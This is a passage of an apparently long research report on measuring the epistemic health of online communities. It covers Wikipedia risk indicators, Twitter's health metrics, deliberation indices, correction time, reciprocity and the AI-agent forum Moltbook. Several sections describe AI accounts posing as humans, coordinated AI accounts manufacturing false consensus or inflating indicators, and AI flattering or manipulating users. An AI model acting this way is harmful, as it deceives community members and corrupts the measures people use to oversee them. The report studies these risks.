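# Indicators for tracking the epistemic health of online communities over time

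## What is a community's epistemic health, and how should an indicator of it be judged?

Online communities settle many questions of fact. Wikipedia editors decide what an article may state about a war or a drug, programmers on question-and-answer sites decide which fix works, and members of a subreddit (a topic forum on the site Reddit) decide whether to believe a rumour. Epistemic health is how well a community forms accurate beliefs, weighs reasons and corrects its errors. An indicator of epistemic health is a number computed regularly from the community's records and used as a sign of that health, roughly as economists use the unemployment rate as a sign of how an economy is doing. Researchers, companies and non-profits have proposed quite a few of these indicators, but no one has published figures for some of the best-known ones. AI systems now write in the same communities, openly or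 not, and one reason to compute the indicators is to find out whether this does harm.

Wikipedia is the easiest case to follow, because almost every step leaves a public record. An editor adds a claim and cites a source. A second editor removes it and gives a reason on the article's discussion page. Others join in, someone finds a better source, and they settle on a wording that most of them can accept. If two sides keep undoing each other's changes (an "edit war"), an administrator may lock the article. Each part of the definition has a counterpart here: the accuracy of the resulting article, the use of sources and arguments on the discussion page, and the time it takes for someone to remove a false claim.

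Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own volunteers, so it also allows comparison. Aragón and Sáez-Trumper (2021), in *A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects*, drew up a list of candidate indicators for all of them. It includes the share of active editors who hold elevated rights, the share of locked articles and the number of citations per article. These figures describe conditions under which errors are more or less likely to survive; none of them counts the errors. The one indicator that the two researchers, both at the Wikimedia Foundation, worked out in full was geographical diversity, which they measured by entropy:

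$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an edition's edits (or page views) that comes from country $i$. The entropy is zero if all the activity comes from one country and rises as the activity spreads more evenly over more countries. Between November 2018 and April 2021, the English, Spanish and Arabic editions had high entropy for both edits and views. The Japanese edition had an extremely low entropy of views, which Aragón and Sáez-Trumper connect with misinformation incidents there. The editions in Cebuano and Waray-Waray, two languages of the Philippines, had edits from many countries but readers from few. This is probably because bots running in various parts of the world produced much of the content.

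Activity is a poor proxy for epistemic health. An edition can resemble a large international community in its number of articles, or even in the spread of its edits, when much of the work is automated.

Civility is also a poor proxy for epistemic health. In a Marketplace interview, *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem* (2019), Rebekah Tromble, a political scientist who led a project on measuring conversation on Twitter, said that swearing and, to some degree, even name-calling can help people be heard. Intolerance aimed at someone's race or gender, she said, instead breaks a basic democratic norm. Editors on a discussion page may be rude to each other and still get the date of a battle right, or may leave a hoax alone because they are too polite to object.

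User satisfaction can even fall as epistemic health improves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, gives the example of an AI assistant that nudges a user towards minority perspectives to encourage critical thought. The user may well find the extra context irrelevant or pedantic. Forum members who have just been shown to be wrong will probably express similar dissatisfaction in their votes and survey answers.

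In *Epistemic Health, Epistemic Immunity and Epistemic Inoculation* (2023), the philosopher Adam Piovarchy and the psychiatrist Scott Siskind define the term more broadly, as how well a person, community or nation is functioning with regard to various epistemic goods or ideals. They distinguish what constitutes epistemic health, such as having true beliefs and being disposed to make reliable inferences, from what improves or degrades it, such as research funding and social trust. Most proposed indicators track things that might improve a community's reasoning, rather than how well it reasons. A wide range of views, for example, can help a community reason well, but only if the community makes use of them.

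### The main proposals

The earliest attempts borrowed their standards from political theory. *Is Twitter a Public Sphere for Online Conflicts?* (2014) started from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of a public sphere, in which citizens debate as equals, and scored Twitter on equality, diversity, reciprocity and quality. For diversity it used the external-internal index,

$$EI = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

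where $E$ counts a user's contacts outside their own ideological camp and $I$ those inside it. Someone who addresses 10 messages to opponents and 30 to allies scores −0.5. The weakness is easy to find: a user who does nothing except insult the other side scores +1, the maximum.

Four years later the non-profit Cortico, which grew out of work at the MIT Media Lab, put forward the list that later projects cite most. Roy, Yi and Stevens (2018), in *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations*, named four indicators and attached a question to each:

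- *Shared attention*: do people talk about the same things?
- *Shared reality*: do they use the same facts?
- *Variety*: do they meet different opinions that rest on those facts?
- *Receptivity*: are they open and civil, and do they listen?

Shared reality comes closest to epistemic health, although a community can agree on things that are false. Roy and colleagues presented the list as a starting point and promised to publish the indicators and the methods behind them, but neither appeared. In a May 2023 update, they wrote that Cortico had decided to build alternatives to social media instead and "never worked on developing health metrics".

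By then the list had already shaped a larger effort. In March 2018 Twitter invited outside researchers to help it measure "conversational health", and credited Cortico with having developed four indicators for the purpose. Jack Dorsey, the company's chief executive at the time, promised "a rigorous and independently vetted set of metrics" and public results, in a statement that The Next Web reprinted. More than 230 proposals came in. Twitter chose two teams. One, at Oxford and Amsterdam, planned to test whether contact between people of different backgrounds reduces prejudice, using software that recognises positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and complex reasoning in text. The other, under Tromble, who was then at Leiden University, set out to build four metrics, which the Milan research group MilaNLP's *Twitter Healthy Conversations* page defines:

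- *Mutual recognition* is the extent to which people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with each other's claims.
- *Diversity of perspectives* covers the range of claims on the platform, the chance that a user will encounter unfamiliar ones, and how polarised the debate is.
- *Incivility* is intensity that breaks the norms of polite talk, including profanity.
- *Intolerance* is an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexuality.

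Mutual recognition is the most relevant of these because it requires evidence that one side has understood what the other claimed. Diversity of perspectives is harder to interpret. Tromble told Marketplace that exposure to a broader range of views strengthens some people's existing views. If so, a rise in measured diversity could precede better reasoning in one community and worse reasoning in another.

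Mathew Ingram reported in the Columbia Journalism Review in late 2019 that the Oxford group had quit by March of that year because it and Twitter could not agree on how the group would receive the data. A Twitter spokesman confirmed to Ingram that the Leiden group had not received any data either. Twitter hired its own health researchers from the summer of 2019, but that team shrank from 15 full-time staff to two, according to Platformer's 2022 article *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart*. No public yearly series of the four metrics seems to exist.

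A later proposal does not require reading the text. In March 2024 the SNF Agora Institute at Johns Hopkins University and New_ Public, a non-profit that works on digital public spaces, released a report called "Dynamic Polycentrism". *How to measure the health of online communities* (Goudreau, 2024) describes the report as an attempt to measure pluralism, meaning a community's ability to hold together despite disagreement. Hahrie Han, the institute's director, explains in an interview with Kramer, in *How to calculate the inclusiveness of online groups*, that nobody knows in advance which line of division will matter. This makes it hard to measure pluralism by listing the groups that disagree and looking at how they treat each other. For example, two years before the interview, Han would not have guessed that Israel and Palestine would be the issue that split American campuses.

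The report therefore looks at the shape of the network. A community is *polycentric* if it has many centres of influence instead of one dominant group, and *dynamic* if the people who form those centres keep changing. Han's best example is offline, a megachurch with 35,000 weekly attenders. It consists of small self-governing groups, for Bible study or rock climbing or new parents, and members drift between them. She expects communities built like this to adapt to a divisive issue that would split others, but she says the idea "is still a hypothesis". The hypothesis is also about democracy rather than accuracy. A forum on alternative medicine could have dozens of shifting centres and still be wrong about most of what it discusses.

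More recent proposals were designed with AI in mind. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) suggests several measures of what it calls epistemic security, including *correction latency*, the time a community takes to agree on whether a piece of media is authentic, and *verification load*, the effort needed to check a claim. Correction latency is directly relevant to the error-correcting part of epistemic health, provided that the community reaches the right answer. The paper presents these as candidate measures for a research agenda and reports no values for them.

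Marchal and colleagues write that "quantifying collective epistemic health is an open problem". They also name two other difficulties, that a loss of thinking skills may take years to show and that AI changes fast enough to undermine any long study of its effects. They do not argue at length that quantification is an open problem. The closest they come to a reason is an earlier observation that society has no single, harmonious set of epistemic goals. Some people want unrestricted speech and others want limits on harmful speech, and standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for textual measures of deliberation, listing varying standards across societies among the reasons discourse quality remains hard to quantify.

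### How AI reaches a community

AI can affect a community by three quite different routes, and they leave different marks in its records.

Undisclosed AI accounts are the most familiar case. Software posts, replies and votes as if it were a person. These accounts inflate the apparent number of members, and if they act together they can create what Marchal and colleagues describe as a false consensus, in which agents produce content that seems to come from several independent sources.

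Members may also post AI-written text under their own names. The accounts are genuine and the reply network (a map of who has replied to whom) may stay the same, but readers can no longer judge from the text how much the poster knows or has thought about the matter. A patient who reads "this worked for me", for example, has reason to care whether the post describes a real person's experience. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that people want to be told when health advice in such a community comes from AI, and that this wish correlates strongly with their trust.

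Some people leave a community, or never join, because they ask a chatbot instead. This isn't AI participation, since no AI posts or votes in the community, so software that looks for AI-written text won't detect it. Fewer questions are posted, and members have no chance to correct answers to the questions they never see. The mix of remaining questions may also change. If people take their easy questions to chatbots, the typical question in the forum becomes harder and takes longer to settle, even though members reason as well as before.

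In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name three ways AI might damage reasoning. It can persuade and manipulate people, by design or as a side effect of flattering them. It encourages *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand mental work over to a tool and may lose the skill themselves. It also creates feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas available to both narrows. Yang and colleagues hold that these loops already make ideas more alike, and may in future also split people into separate camps. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) also lists the homogenisation of beliefs, and adds an "epistemic flood". The concern is that a plausible paragraph now takes seconds to produce, while a volunteer may still need an hour to check it.

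Yang and colleagues write about individuals and societies, but it is reasonable to extend their mechanisms to a single forum. Persuasion by coordinated accounts might appear as unusually fast agreement, offloading as fewer objections and slower corrections, and feedback loops as a shrinking range of positions. Each of these changes also has innocent explanations. An indicator should also be able to show improvement, since Yang and colleagues think AI could greatly improve collective reasoning, though not by default.

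### Validity

Epistemic health cannot be observed directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such things unobservable theoretical constructs and show how easily people confuse them with the numbers used to measure them. For example, American school districts have measured teachers' effectiveness by changes in their students' test scores. COMPAS, a scoring system used by US courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, though an arrest depends on where police look as well as on what a person has done.

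Jacobs and Wallach begin with something much simpler, a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If errors are random and lean neither way, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. But collecting more data from an online community does not correct errors that lean one way. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would not remove the exaggeration.

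*Construct validity* is the degree to which an indicator captures the concept it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, divides it into several parts: the measure should cover all the relevant aspects of the concept, agree with other measures of it, fit what researchers already know about it, and predict related things that they can observe. Measures of the same concept can disagree. Aragón and Sáez-Trumper report that on Wikipedia, signals of article quality such as the number of edits and editors do not always correlate with "featured" status, which each language edition's volunteers give to their best articles.

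*Criterion validity* is the degree to which an indicator agrees with an independent outcome. For a question-and-answer site, the outcome could be the share of accepted answers that experts later find correct. This requirement is harder to meet than accurately measuring the intended property, and more informative. A measure of viewpoint diversity may be perfectly accurate and still have no bearing on whether the community gets things right.

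Neither kind of checking can settle what epistemic health is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about how to measure fairness are often disputes about what fairness is, which no statistic can resolve, and the same is true of epistemic health. Imagine a forum whose members nearly always reach the right answer because they defer to two experts. The forum is very accurate, but its members do a poor job of weighing reasons, and it will be in trouble when the experts leave. Anyone who publishes an indicator has to state whether it is meant to track accuracy or how well members weigh reasons.

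### Manipulability and data access

An indicator also needs to be hard to manipulate, meaning that it is hard to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. University rankings are a well-documented case. *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025) responds to inflated publication and citation counts with an index based on retracted papers and papers in journals that the major databases have expelled, arguing that these outcomes are harder to manipulate because they can be verified. The equivalent in an online community would be a count of answers that later proved false. Most of the proposals above rely instead on replies, contacts and the wording of posts, which software can now produce in any quantity, and swarms of coordinated AI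 accounts make this even easier.

The test of data access is whether someone outside the company can obtain the records year after year. The Twitter project collapsed because its access depended on goodwill. Limits on data can also affect how a measure is defined. The 2014 study of Twitter defined reciprocity as the length of the longest conversation across ideological lines, and used the longest rather than the average because Twitter's interface released no more than 3,200 tweets per user. Reciprocity more often means the share of links in a reply network that are returned, so the word can refer to different quantities in different studies. Access has since become worse. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the major platforms closed the interfaces that had given researchers free data on a large scale, a loss that new European Union rules may partly reverse.

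### The same meaning every year

Anyone who wants to track a community over time has to meet a fourth demand: the measure must mean the same thing each year. The height equation can be extended to show why. Let $h_t$ be a community's actual epistemic health in year $t$ and $x_t$ the value of the indicator:

$$x_t = a + b\,h_t + \epsilon_t$$

Validity requires that $b$ differ clearly from zero and have a known sign, so that the indicator $x_t$ moves when health $h_t$ does. An indicator is manipulable if someone can change $x_t$ without changing $h_t$. Comparing years also requires that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. If they drift, $x_t$ can rise or fall for a decade even though the community's reasoning has not changed.

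Indicators can drift because of how researchers obtain their data. *Some Provocations to Social Media Researchers after the Cambridge Analytica Moment* (Bruns, 2019) recounts a 2019 lecture in which Tromble described a comparison between Twitter's two free data feeds and a full commercial set of tweets on the same keyword. The search feed favoured verified accounts and tweets with several hashtags, and the streaming feed contained far more retweets. Twitter had not announced these selection rules and could change them at any time. Deletion causes a similar problem. After several months, enough tweets and accounts have vanished to alter the network substantially, so if a researcher collects tweets from 2020 and 2024 in the same week of 2024, more of the 2020 tweets will be missing.

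AI can change what an indicator means even when the records are complete. A long, well-organised reply with references used to be a fair sign that someone had put effort into it, but it is a much weaker sign now that chatbots can write one on request.

Anyone designing an indicator must also decide whose posts to count. Tromble told Marketplace that bots did not make her task harder, because her team wanted to measure the whole environment and bots are part of it. That choice works well for describing what a reader encounters, but poorly for finding out whether the people in a community have changed. Suppose that human members cite a source in 40 per cent of their posts every year, and that AI accounts, which always cite one, grow from none of the posts to half of them. The figure for the whole forum rises from 40 to 70 per cent, although the human members cite sources no more often than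 before. A *human-only series*, the same indicator recomputed over accounts believed to be human, would stay at 40. Publishing both figures would separate a change in people from a change in the mix of accounts, as long as somebody can tell the accounts apart and the human members write their own posts.

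## Can the quality of a community's reasoning be measured directly?

If reciprocity in a forum's reply network rises from 20 to 30 per cent in a year, the change may reflect better reasoning or be unrelated to it. To find out, a researcher has to collect figures from many communities, or over many years, and check whether higher reciprocity goes together with better reasoning. This requires a second measurement, either of the reasoning itself or of its results. Without it, nobody can say whether reciprocity, viewpoint diversity or any other indirect indicator has criterion validity.

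The second measurement also has to be independent of the first. Loveland and Popescu (2011) scored the quality of deliberation in online threads by multiplying the average number of posts per contributor by the share of posts that responded to an earlier one. Reciprocity would probably correlate with this score because both depend on replies, so the correlation would not be evidence that anyone had reasoned well.

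### Scoring the text

The best-known attempt to score the reasoning itself is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues presented in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). Like the 2014 study of Twitter, it starts from Habermas's ideas about debate, but its authors designed it for parliaments. Coders go through a debate speech by speech and score only the passages that contain a *demand*, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. They use seven categories:

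| Category | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeal to a group's interests | 2: appeal to the common good |
| Respect for groups that a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
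| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: speaker ignores them | 3: speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: a compromise that fits the current agenda |

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. One member argued for taxing men and women separately, saying this helps abused women find the courage to leave home. The coders gave the speech 2 out of 3 for level of justification because it made one complete link between the proposal and a benefit. They did not have to judge whether separate taxation has that effect.

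Two of the authors coded the 56 relevant speeches independently and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent. They agreed least often on level of justification, at 73 per cent. These are good results for reliability, the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same answer. But *Conclusion and research outlook* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) points out that successful reliability tests "do not automatically mean that the measure is valid". The political scientists Bächtiger and Lindell also note that researchers have not established threshold values for high and low quality, so a score can rank two debates without showing that either is good.

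Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the index because coders cannot observe it, and they acknowledge that the coding does not cover the substance of arguments. This omission matters for epistemic health because a forum member who politely gives two complete arguments for refusing a vaccine, both resting on a retracted study, would score well. A member who replies only that the journal retracted the study would get no score, since the reply makes no demand. The index suits Wikipedia's discussion pages better, because editors there usually propose a change to an article.

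There are many alternatives to the Discourse Quality Index. In *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, Gillespie and Goddard (2023) reviewed 67 empirical studies of online conversation and found 123 different indicators, such as disagreement, incivility and justification. They judged the indicators to have middling to low reliability and low criterion validity. Construct validity was high for only two aspects of deliberation, civility and rationality.

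The low marks mostly reflect missing tests of agreement between coders. The review rated an indicator's reliability as low if agreement was below 0.50 or if the study didn't report it. The average among studies that reported it was a respectable 0.78. Fully automated indicators got a high mark by default, because a fixed program always gives the same output for the same text, even if that output is wrong.

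Criterion validity was low for a similar reason. Researchers more often tried to explain the indicators than checked whether they predicted anything outside the text. Among the exceptions, Han (2018) asked people to rate Twitter conversations and found modest links between the ratings and features of the text. Hopp and colleagues (2020) compared software's incivility scores with users' own reports of how uncivil they had been. Both studies usefully checked the text against people's perceptions, but neither checked whether the people in the conversation were right.

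Researchers had relied entirely on hand coding for 100 of the 123 indicators, which is too slow for a large forum. A language model can score a whole archive cheaply, but it is less clear how well. *From DQI to C-DQI* had six models apply the original index to 100 transcripts from committees of the Israeli parliament. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, the models averaged 0.40 overall but only 0.08 on level of justification. Agreement on decorum was as high as 0.83 with other scoring schemes, which a language model had drafted for the purpose, but decorum matters less for epistemic health than justification does.

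The length of the passages may be part of the reason. The models scored segments of up to 1,500 words with many speakers, whereas Steenbergen and colleagues scored one speech at a time. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used a model to score each message in an online chat and found high consistency with a second model and in a human check of 108 messages.

Even consistent scores need to be checked against something else. *From DQI to C-DQI* compared its scores with an overall rating of each transcript and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.66. But the ratings came from another language model that read the same transcripts three turns at a time. On a test set of 50 exchanges, that model matched human judgements 82 per cent of the time. The correlations show that two ways of reading a transcript give similar results, but not whether the committees that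 scored higher made better decisions.

In a yearly series, the same model has to score every year's posts. If a researcher scores the 2025 posts with one model and the 2026 posts with its successor, a jump in the scores may come from the change of model. It is safer to use a model whose weights the researcher can download and keep, and to rescore the whole archive whenever the researcher has to replace that model.

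### Comparing opinions with reasons

The Deliberative Reason Index compares what people believe about an issue with what they want done about it, without using the text of their discussion. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues computed it for 19 organised forums in *How Deliberation Happens* (2023). Most of the forums were groups of citizens picked partly by lot to discuss a single issue.

In one of these forums, 12 people in Queensland, Australia, discussed the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before and after the discussion, each participant privately sorted a set of statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". The statements included claims that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the track was important for access to remote areas. Each participant then ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. Surveys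 for the index generally use 20 to 40 statements and fewer than 10 options.

The calculation works on pairs of people. Let $r$ be the correlation between two participants' answers to the statements, and $q$ the correlation between their rankings of the options. If both connect reasons to options in the same way, they should agree about the options to the same extent as they agree about the reasons, so $r$ and $q$ should be equal. The pair's distance from that ideal is

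$$d = \frac{|r - q|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The distance is about 0.5 for two people who share most of their reasons ($r = 0.8$) but hardly agree on what to do ($q = 0.1$). It is zero for two people who disagree equally about both ($r = q = -0.4$), so a group can score well without reaching consensus. Niemeyer and colleagues combine the distances for all pairs into one number, which is near zero if the pattern looks random and rises as the distances shrink.

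In Queensland the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the discussion, the participants had agreed much more about the reasons than about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys, which is fairly good evidence that the discussion caused the increase.

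A forum's logs contain almost none of the data this calculation requires. Members post about whatever they like, many read without posting, and nobody ranks all the options. A researcher would have to write a survey for each issue and persuade the same members to answer it twice, in private. Scores are strictly comparable only if they come from the same survey, so a score on vaccines one year could not be properly compared with a score on a war the next. A community with one long-running dispute could repeat the same survey every year, but it would need to make sure that people, not their chatbots, were filling it in. ZDA's *Triage against the Machine*, a research project in Switzerland, already uses the index to study how well language models reproduce human deliberative reasoning.

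A group can also score high while being wrong, because Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the substance of its conclusions. They expect people who consider everything relevant to tend to drop conspiracy theories, but the index will still be high if the members of a forum all believe the same theory and draw consistent conclusions from it.

### Errors and corrections

A community's results test its reasoning more directly than text or surveys do. The simplest measure is accuracy on questions that outside evidence, such as a court ruling or a large drug trial, later settles. A researcher lists the questions on which the community took a clear position beforehand and counts how often it was right.

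Accuracy is hard to measure from a small number of questions. If a forum was right on 40 questions out of 50, its accuracy is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 91 per cent. A fall to 70 per cent the next year could easily be due to chance. The questions may also be harder one year than the next. Comparing two communities, such as two language editions of Wikipedia, on the same questions helps control for difficulty. Even then, the questions that get settled are unrepresentative, because a rumour about a footballer's transfer is settled within weeks, while a dispute about the causes of a war may never be.

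Correction time is the time between the appearance of an error and its removal. Imagine that a researcher follows five false claims on a wiki in each of two years and stops watching each claim after 100 days:

| Days until correction | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 | not corrected |
| Second year | 1 | 2 | not corrected | not corrected | not corrected |

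The community has clearly got worse. Yet if the researcher averages only the corrected claims, correction time falls from 9.25 days to 1.5, because the slow cases are no longer counted. The decline does show in the median over all five claims, which rises from 4 days to more than 100, and in the share of claims still uncorrected after a week, which rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

Speed of correction can mislead on its own, because a false claim removed within five minutes may be back within ten. A third measure is the share of corrections that last, for instance those still in place after 90 days. Researchers can measure both speed and durability on Wikipedia, where edit histories date every change. On most forums, the mistaken post stays up and the correction appears below it, so a researcher might count the error as corrected once an accurate reply has more votes than the mistaken post.

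Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. If the researcher uses only the community's own corrections, the count will miss errors that nobody notices. A community in serious trouble cannot be relied on to find its own errors, so the list has to come from outside specialists or another source that the community does not control, even though this is expensive and brings in the specialists' own mistakes.

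### A Wikipedia that failed

Aragón and Sáez-Trumper meant their indicators to form the core of a Wikipedia Knowledge Integrity Risk Observatory, a dashboard that would show volunteers which language editions were at risk. They wanted each indicator to be easy to interpret, comparable across editions, independent of language and possible to update regularly. Counts meet these requirements best, so their list consists of counts and distributions.

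The indicators fall into eight categories. Three describe the community's capacity, governance and demographics, and three describe the content's verifiability, quality and controversiality. The last two cover attention from outside media and the political situation of the countries where editors and readers live. In 2021 the dashboard was still a plan, and the published figures on geographical spread covered only editions with more than 500,000 articles.

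The Croatian edition, with about 213,000 articles, was too small to be included. It is also the best-documented case of a Wikipedia that stopped correcting its errors. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled it and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. For example, Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime murdered prisoners at the Jasenovac concentration camp during the Second World War, but between 2017 and 2020 the edition's article on Jasenovac described it as a "collection and labor camp" and gave death tolls from known denialists the same weight as those from professional historians. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp.

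Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people, including editors of both editions, to investigate why this happened to the Croatian edition and not to the Serbian one, which faced similar threats. An early leader of the Serbian edition had offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month. The Croatian edition's founders drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and for a time their successors had practically only one active "bureaucrat", the role that can appoint administrators. The ruling group agreed on its decisions in private chats, blocked its critics and placed allies among the "checkusers", who can see the technical data that would expose fake accounts. Unlike the Serbian edition, the Croatian edition had no written procedure for removing an administrator.

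Kharazian and colleagues did not compute the observatory's indicators, but their account is detailed enough to suggest how several of them would have looked:

| Category | Indicator | Probable reading for the Croatian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Active editors | Low: 181 a month, against 318 on the Serbian edition |
| Governance | Requests for comment on Wikimedia's shared site | Clear warning: editors complained there about nationalism and abuse by administrators |
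| Governance | Share of accounts blocked | High, but a wave of spam would have the same effect |
| Demographics | Spread of edits by country | Uninformative: the Italian and Polish editions also lack diversity |
| Verifiability | Citations per article | Possibly normal, since denialists' work can be cited too |
| Quality | The community's own grades | Misleading, because the captured community awards them |
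| Controversiality | Locked articles and edit wars | Unclear: disputes may decline once critics have left |

The shortage of editors is less striking relative to the number of speakers. Croatian has about 4.9 million native speakers and Serbian about 7.3 million, so the Croatian edition had 37 active editors per million speakers and the Serbian edition 44. That gap would have alarmed almost no one. The requests for comment are the most promising item in the table, but they depend on editors who know where to complain and haven't given up.

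Text-based measures would have had mixed results. Coders using the Discourse Quality Index might have noticed a lack of respect, since the Wikimedia Foundation later found "outright bullying" by the administrators and their allies. But they could not have scored the private chats where the group made its decisions. Some of the suppression also looked like legitimate editing. One former editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators repeatedly deleted contributions on LGBT subjects, citing technicalities of language or style.

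Correction time would have given opposite results depending on who defined the errors. If outside historians had defined them, the false description of Jasenovac would have counted as an error that stood for years. But the administrators treated "extermination camp" as an error, so the faster they reverted editors who wrote it, the healthier the edition would have appeared. Under their definition, $b$ in the equation from the previous section would have turned negative, because the indicator would have improved as the community's epistemic health declined.

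One could also check whether an edition has written rules for removing administrators. The Croatian edition would have failed, since its page on administrators still contained no such procedure in June 2021. But a volunteer with Wikipedia-wide duties told Kharazian and colleagues that small editions often lack these rules because their few members know each other well, so the check would raise many false alarms. One captured edition and one that avoided capture are too few to estimate how many. Kharazian and colleagues mention reports of similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions, so those are the obvious places to try the check next.

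An outside audit of accuracy would have been the most direct test, provided that it covered the right articles. If 500 of the 213,000 Croatian articles were seriously distorted, a random sample of 200 would have had little more than a one in three chance of including any of them, because most articles are on subjects such as villages, beetles and footballers. An auditor would do better to sample articles on wars, politicians and other subjects that someone has a motive to distort, and to compare them with the same articles in other languages.

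## What does reciprocity show?

Reciprocity can be computed from just a record of who replied to whom, so anyone who can download a forum's threads can measure it without reading them, whereas an outside audit of accuracy requires specialists and a good deal of money. The argument for using it is that people who reason together have to answer each other. One member makes a claim, another objects, and the first either defends the claim or drops it. If hardly anyone replies to the people who reply to them, such exchanges can't be happening often.

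Suppose that Ana asks a forum whether a cheap water filter removes lead. Ben replies that it does, and Ana asks him for a source. Carla replies to Ana that it doesn't, and Dev asks Carla how she knows. The reply network has four arrows: Ben to Ana, Ana to Ben, Carla to Ana, and Dev to Carla. Only Ben and Ana have replied to each other, so two of the four arrows have a counterpart in the opposite direction and reciprocity is 0.5. Further replies from Ben to Ana would change nothing, because an arrow records only that one person has replied to another at least once. In general,

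$$r = \frac{L^{\leftrightarrow}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the number of arrows and $L^{\leftrightarrow}$ is the number that have a counterpart.

Chance alone produces some mutual pairs. If every member replied to a random half of the others, about half of the arrows would have a counterpart even though nobody cared who had replied to them. In 2004 the physicists Diego Garlaschelli and Maria Loffredo proposed a correction based on the network's density $a$, which is the share of all possible arrows that exist. Among $N$ people, $N(N-1)$ arrows are possible, so

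$$a = \frac{L}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r - a}{1 - a}$$

The corrected value $\rho$ is zero if mutual replies are as common as expected by chance, negative if they are rarer, and 1 if every arrow has a matching arrow in the opposite direction.

Researchers often report two other figures alongside reciprocity. *Thread depth* is the number of steps from the original post, so a comment on the post has depth 1 and a reply to that comment has depth 2. In Ana's thread the average depth is 1.5. The *unanswered share* is the proportion of comments that get no reply. Here it is half, because nobody answered Ana's request for a source or Dev's question to Carla. Those were the only two requests for evidence in the thread, and a reciprocity of 0.5 does not show that both went unanswered.

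### Adding AI accounts to a human forum

A hypothetical forum of 100 people has 500 arrows, 200 of them in mutual pairs. Ten AI accounts then join in one of two ways. In the first, each AI account replies to 50 people, and a tenth of those replies get an answer. In the second, each AI account replies to all the other AI accounts and to no one else.

| Forum | Arrows | Arrows with a counterpart | $r$ | Corrected for density |
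|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| AI accounts reply to people | 1,050 | 300 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| AI accounts reply to one another | 590 | 290 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Reciprocity falls by more than a quarter in the first case and rises by almost a quarter in the second, though no tie between two people has changed. The density correction doesn't help because it accounts for the number of arrows but not for who sends them. Someone could use the second method to make the forum look healthier.

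A human-only series, which leaves out the AI accounts and every arrow to or from them, would stay at 0.40 in both cases. It would also show a real change that the overall figure obscures. Suppose the 50 answers people gave to AI accounts replaced 50 answers they would have given each other, each from a different mutual pair. Only 100 of the remaining 450 arrows between people would then have a counterpart, and human-only reciprocity would fall from 0.40 to 0.22. A forum that uses reciprocity therefore needs the human-only series, even though AI-text detectors and other ways of telling the accounts apart make mistakes.

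### Reciprocity on Moltbook

The largest body of data on how AI accounts reply comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Its members are AI agents, programs built on language models that read, post and comment on behalf of the people who set them up. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. Reciprocity was 0.197. The density was only 0.0020, so correcting for it lowers reciprocity to about 0.195, and the correction will be similarly small in any large forum. The average depth was 1.07, and 93.5 per cent of comments got no reply. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, including advertisements for cryptocurrencies, so many of these comments gave other agents little reason to reply.

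Four other studies found far lower reciprocity. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) covers the forum's first week, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 12 days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covers 61 days.

| Study | Period | What counts as mutual | Reciprocity |
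|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Each account has replied to a post or comment by the other | 19.7% |
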